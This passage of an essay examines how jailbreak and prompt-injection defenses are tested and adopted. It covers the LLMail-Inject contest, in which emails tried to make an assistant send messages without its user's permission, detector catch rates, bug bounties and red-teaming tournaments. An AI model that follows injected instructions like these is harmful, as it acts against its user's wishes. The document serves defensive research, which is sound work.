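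Deployment reports exist too, including Cisco's account of how it updates filters and Google's paper on its probes. But companies choose what to disclose, and Cisco's account gives no detection rates. A conference that accepted such reports could require them to include at least the period covered, the flag rate, the delay for the slowest 1% of requests, and the changes the team made after launch. Some companies would then decline to publish, because the figures might help attackers or embarrass the company. Few academics would write these papers unless university departments and funders counted them when hiring and awarding grants.

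### Tests hosted by a company

Letting outsiders test their defenses on live traffic would be the most useful reform for addressing false positives. A researcher would submit a filter, and the company would run it in shadow deployment for a month, then report the flag rate, the added delay and a summary of the filter's mistakes. No company is known to have done this publicly with an outsider's jailbreak defense.

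For a product the size of the travel insurer's chatbot, the computing would again cost about $1,440. If the filter flagged 0.05% of 3 million requests, staff would have 1,500 flags to review, which would take 125 hours at five minutes each. The company would also have to protect its users' privacy and check that the submitted code was safe to run. It might publish only the results that made its own filter look good, so the company and the researchers would need to agree in advance on what to release. Researchers also couldn't prepare a probe for a closed model without access to its activations.

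The closest example so far is a prompt injection contest with simulated traffic, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). A team from Microsoft and several universities organized it around an imaginary email assistant. Participants wrote emails that tried to make the assistant send a message without its user's permission. Success was easy to check, because the assistant either sent the intended message or didn't.

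The contest compared published defenses with Prompt Shield, a classifier that Microsoft sells. The organizers set the detectors to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. Participants knew how the defenses worked but not every detail, such as the exact markings Spotlighting used. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts in two phases, and the organizers strengthened the defenses in between.

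| Defense | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before success | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | | | |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |
| All four together | 17% | | | |

The first results column covers only GPT-4o mini on the contest's fourth level, in which the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. The averages in the next column come from all levels of the first phase and vary enormously between teams. For the last two columns, the organizers reran the original versions of the detectors on attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email. TaskTracker is a probe that compares the model's activations before and after the model reads the email.

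The commercial product did worst, but it could still be a reasonable choice because the judge costs much more to run and, according to the organizers, the open-weight classifiers available at the time had higher false positive rates. In the rerun, none of the three detectors flagged a harmless synthetic email. But the organizers had calibrated on only about 300 of these emails, and finding no errors in a sample that small would still be consistent with a true false positive rate of about 1%.

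In the second phase, nobody beat all the defenses together on GPT-4o mini, but the organizers had changed so many things at once that they can't tell which change helped. The collected attacks were still useful afterward. Meta's model trained with SecAlign had let through under 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of the collected attacks worked on it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues released the platform, the attacks and four of the defenses. They couldn't release Microsoft's classifier, so they published whether it flagged each submission, which lets others check the analysis without having the product. Microsoft updated the classifier between the phases, though it may have planned to do so anyway, and the new version caught 68% of the first-phase attacks, up from 60%.

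### Prizes and bounties

Most of the prize money goes to attackers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings in its general bounty program (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it hadn't yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

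Bounties work well for testing a defense that a company already intends to use. Someone who finds a flaw gets paid, and the company can fix it before launch. But bounties don't reward anyone for inventing a better filter or making an existing one cheaper. They also depend on skilled testers, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new testers. It also runs private contests whose participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so other researchers may never learn the results.

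These contests have changed how companies and governments test models. Gray Swan built its recurring prompt injection contest with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers, and NIST's AI center helped analyze the data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the contest among the safety tests of the company's own model and lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. But there is no public sign that a contest led a company to adopt an outsider's defense.

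Amazon has tried paying defenders as well as attackers. *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* describes the company's 2025 tournament, in which university teams either attacked AI coding assistants or defended them. Each of the ten teams received $250,000 in sponsorship and computing credits, and the winners and runners-up shared another $700,000, half of which went to defenders. The total of $3.2 million is more than ten times the prize money in the Gray Swan contest.

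The defenders started from an 8-billion-parameter model that Amazon had built for the event. They lost points if their models refused too much, so a team couldn't win by blocking everything. Gang Wang, who advised the winning defenders, said that most academic teams have no access to models of this quality or to the infrastructure for testing defenses at scale.

An Amazon executive said the teams' strategies would "directly inform" how the company builds its models, but Amazon doesn't name a defense it adopted. For the 2026 tournament, it gave teams access to the tools it sells for building models. The University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* quotes an organizer who wants "innovations that engineers can actually use". A defense built with Amazon's tools should be easier for the company to adopt, but it may be harder for others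 to use.

A sponsor that cared mainly about adoption could hold back part of the prize until a defense had run in a product for six months. That would encourage teams to reduce delay and false positives. It would also give the sponsor's engineers a lot of influence over who got paid, and a team with a good defense might miss out on the rest of the prize because the product changed.

Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest case of a defense that a company used after the public had attacked it. Each round of testing exposed weaknesses that led to a new design. But Anthropic invented the defense itself, so the case shows that paid testing can improve a defense a company already wants, not that it can persuade a company to adopt someone else's.

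### Research with no product in mind

If conferences applied all these requirements to every paper, they would reject some work that deserves to be published. Activation probes, for instance, began as a research tool, and the early papers on them could not yet have reported a false positive rate on chatbot traffic.

Failed defenses can be valuable too. Broken image defenses taught researchers how to test against an attacker who adapts, which now helps companies whose products have nothing to do with image classifiers. With CaMeL and similar designs, researchers are exploring how to protect agents without having to recognize every attack, though these designs suit only some tasks today. Universities can fund such work even when a company with a launch in three months has little reason to.

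Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't solve a small, precisely defined problem, they have little hope of solving the larger and vaguer one. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that even the simplified image problem remains unsolved after a decade of work. A simplified jailbreak problem could also go unsolved for another decade, but it would at least let researchers tell whether one method was better than another, which they often can't do now.

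Their proposed labels would also help product teams. The travel insurer's customers write ordinary sentences, so a defense against gibberish suffixes would help it little. If the paper were labeled at the start as a study of suffixes, chosen because they are easy to measure, the insurer's team could skip it and other researchers could still learn from it.
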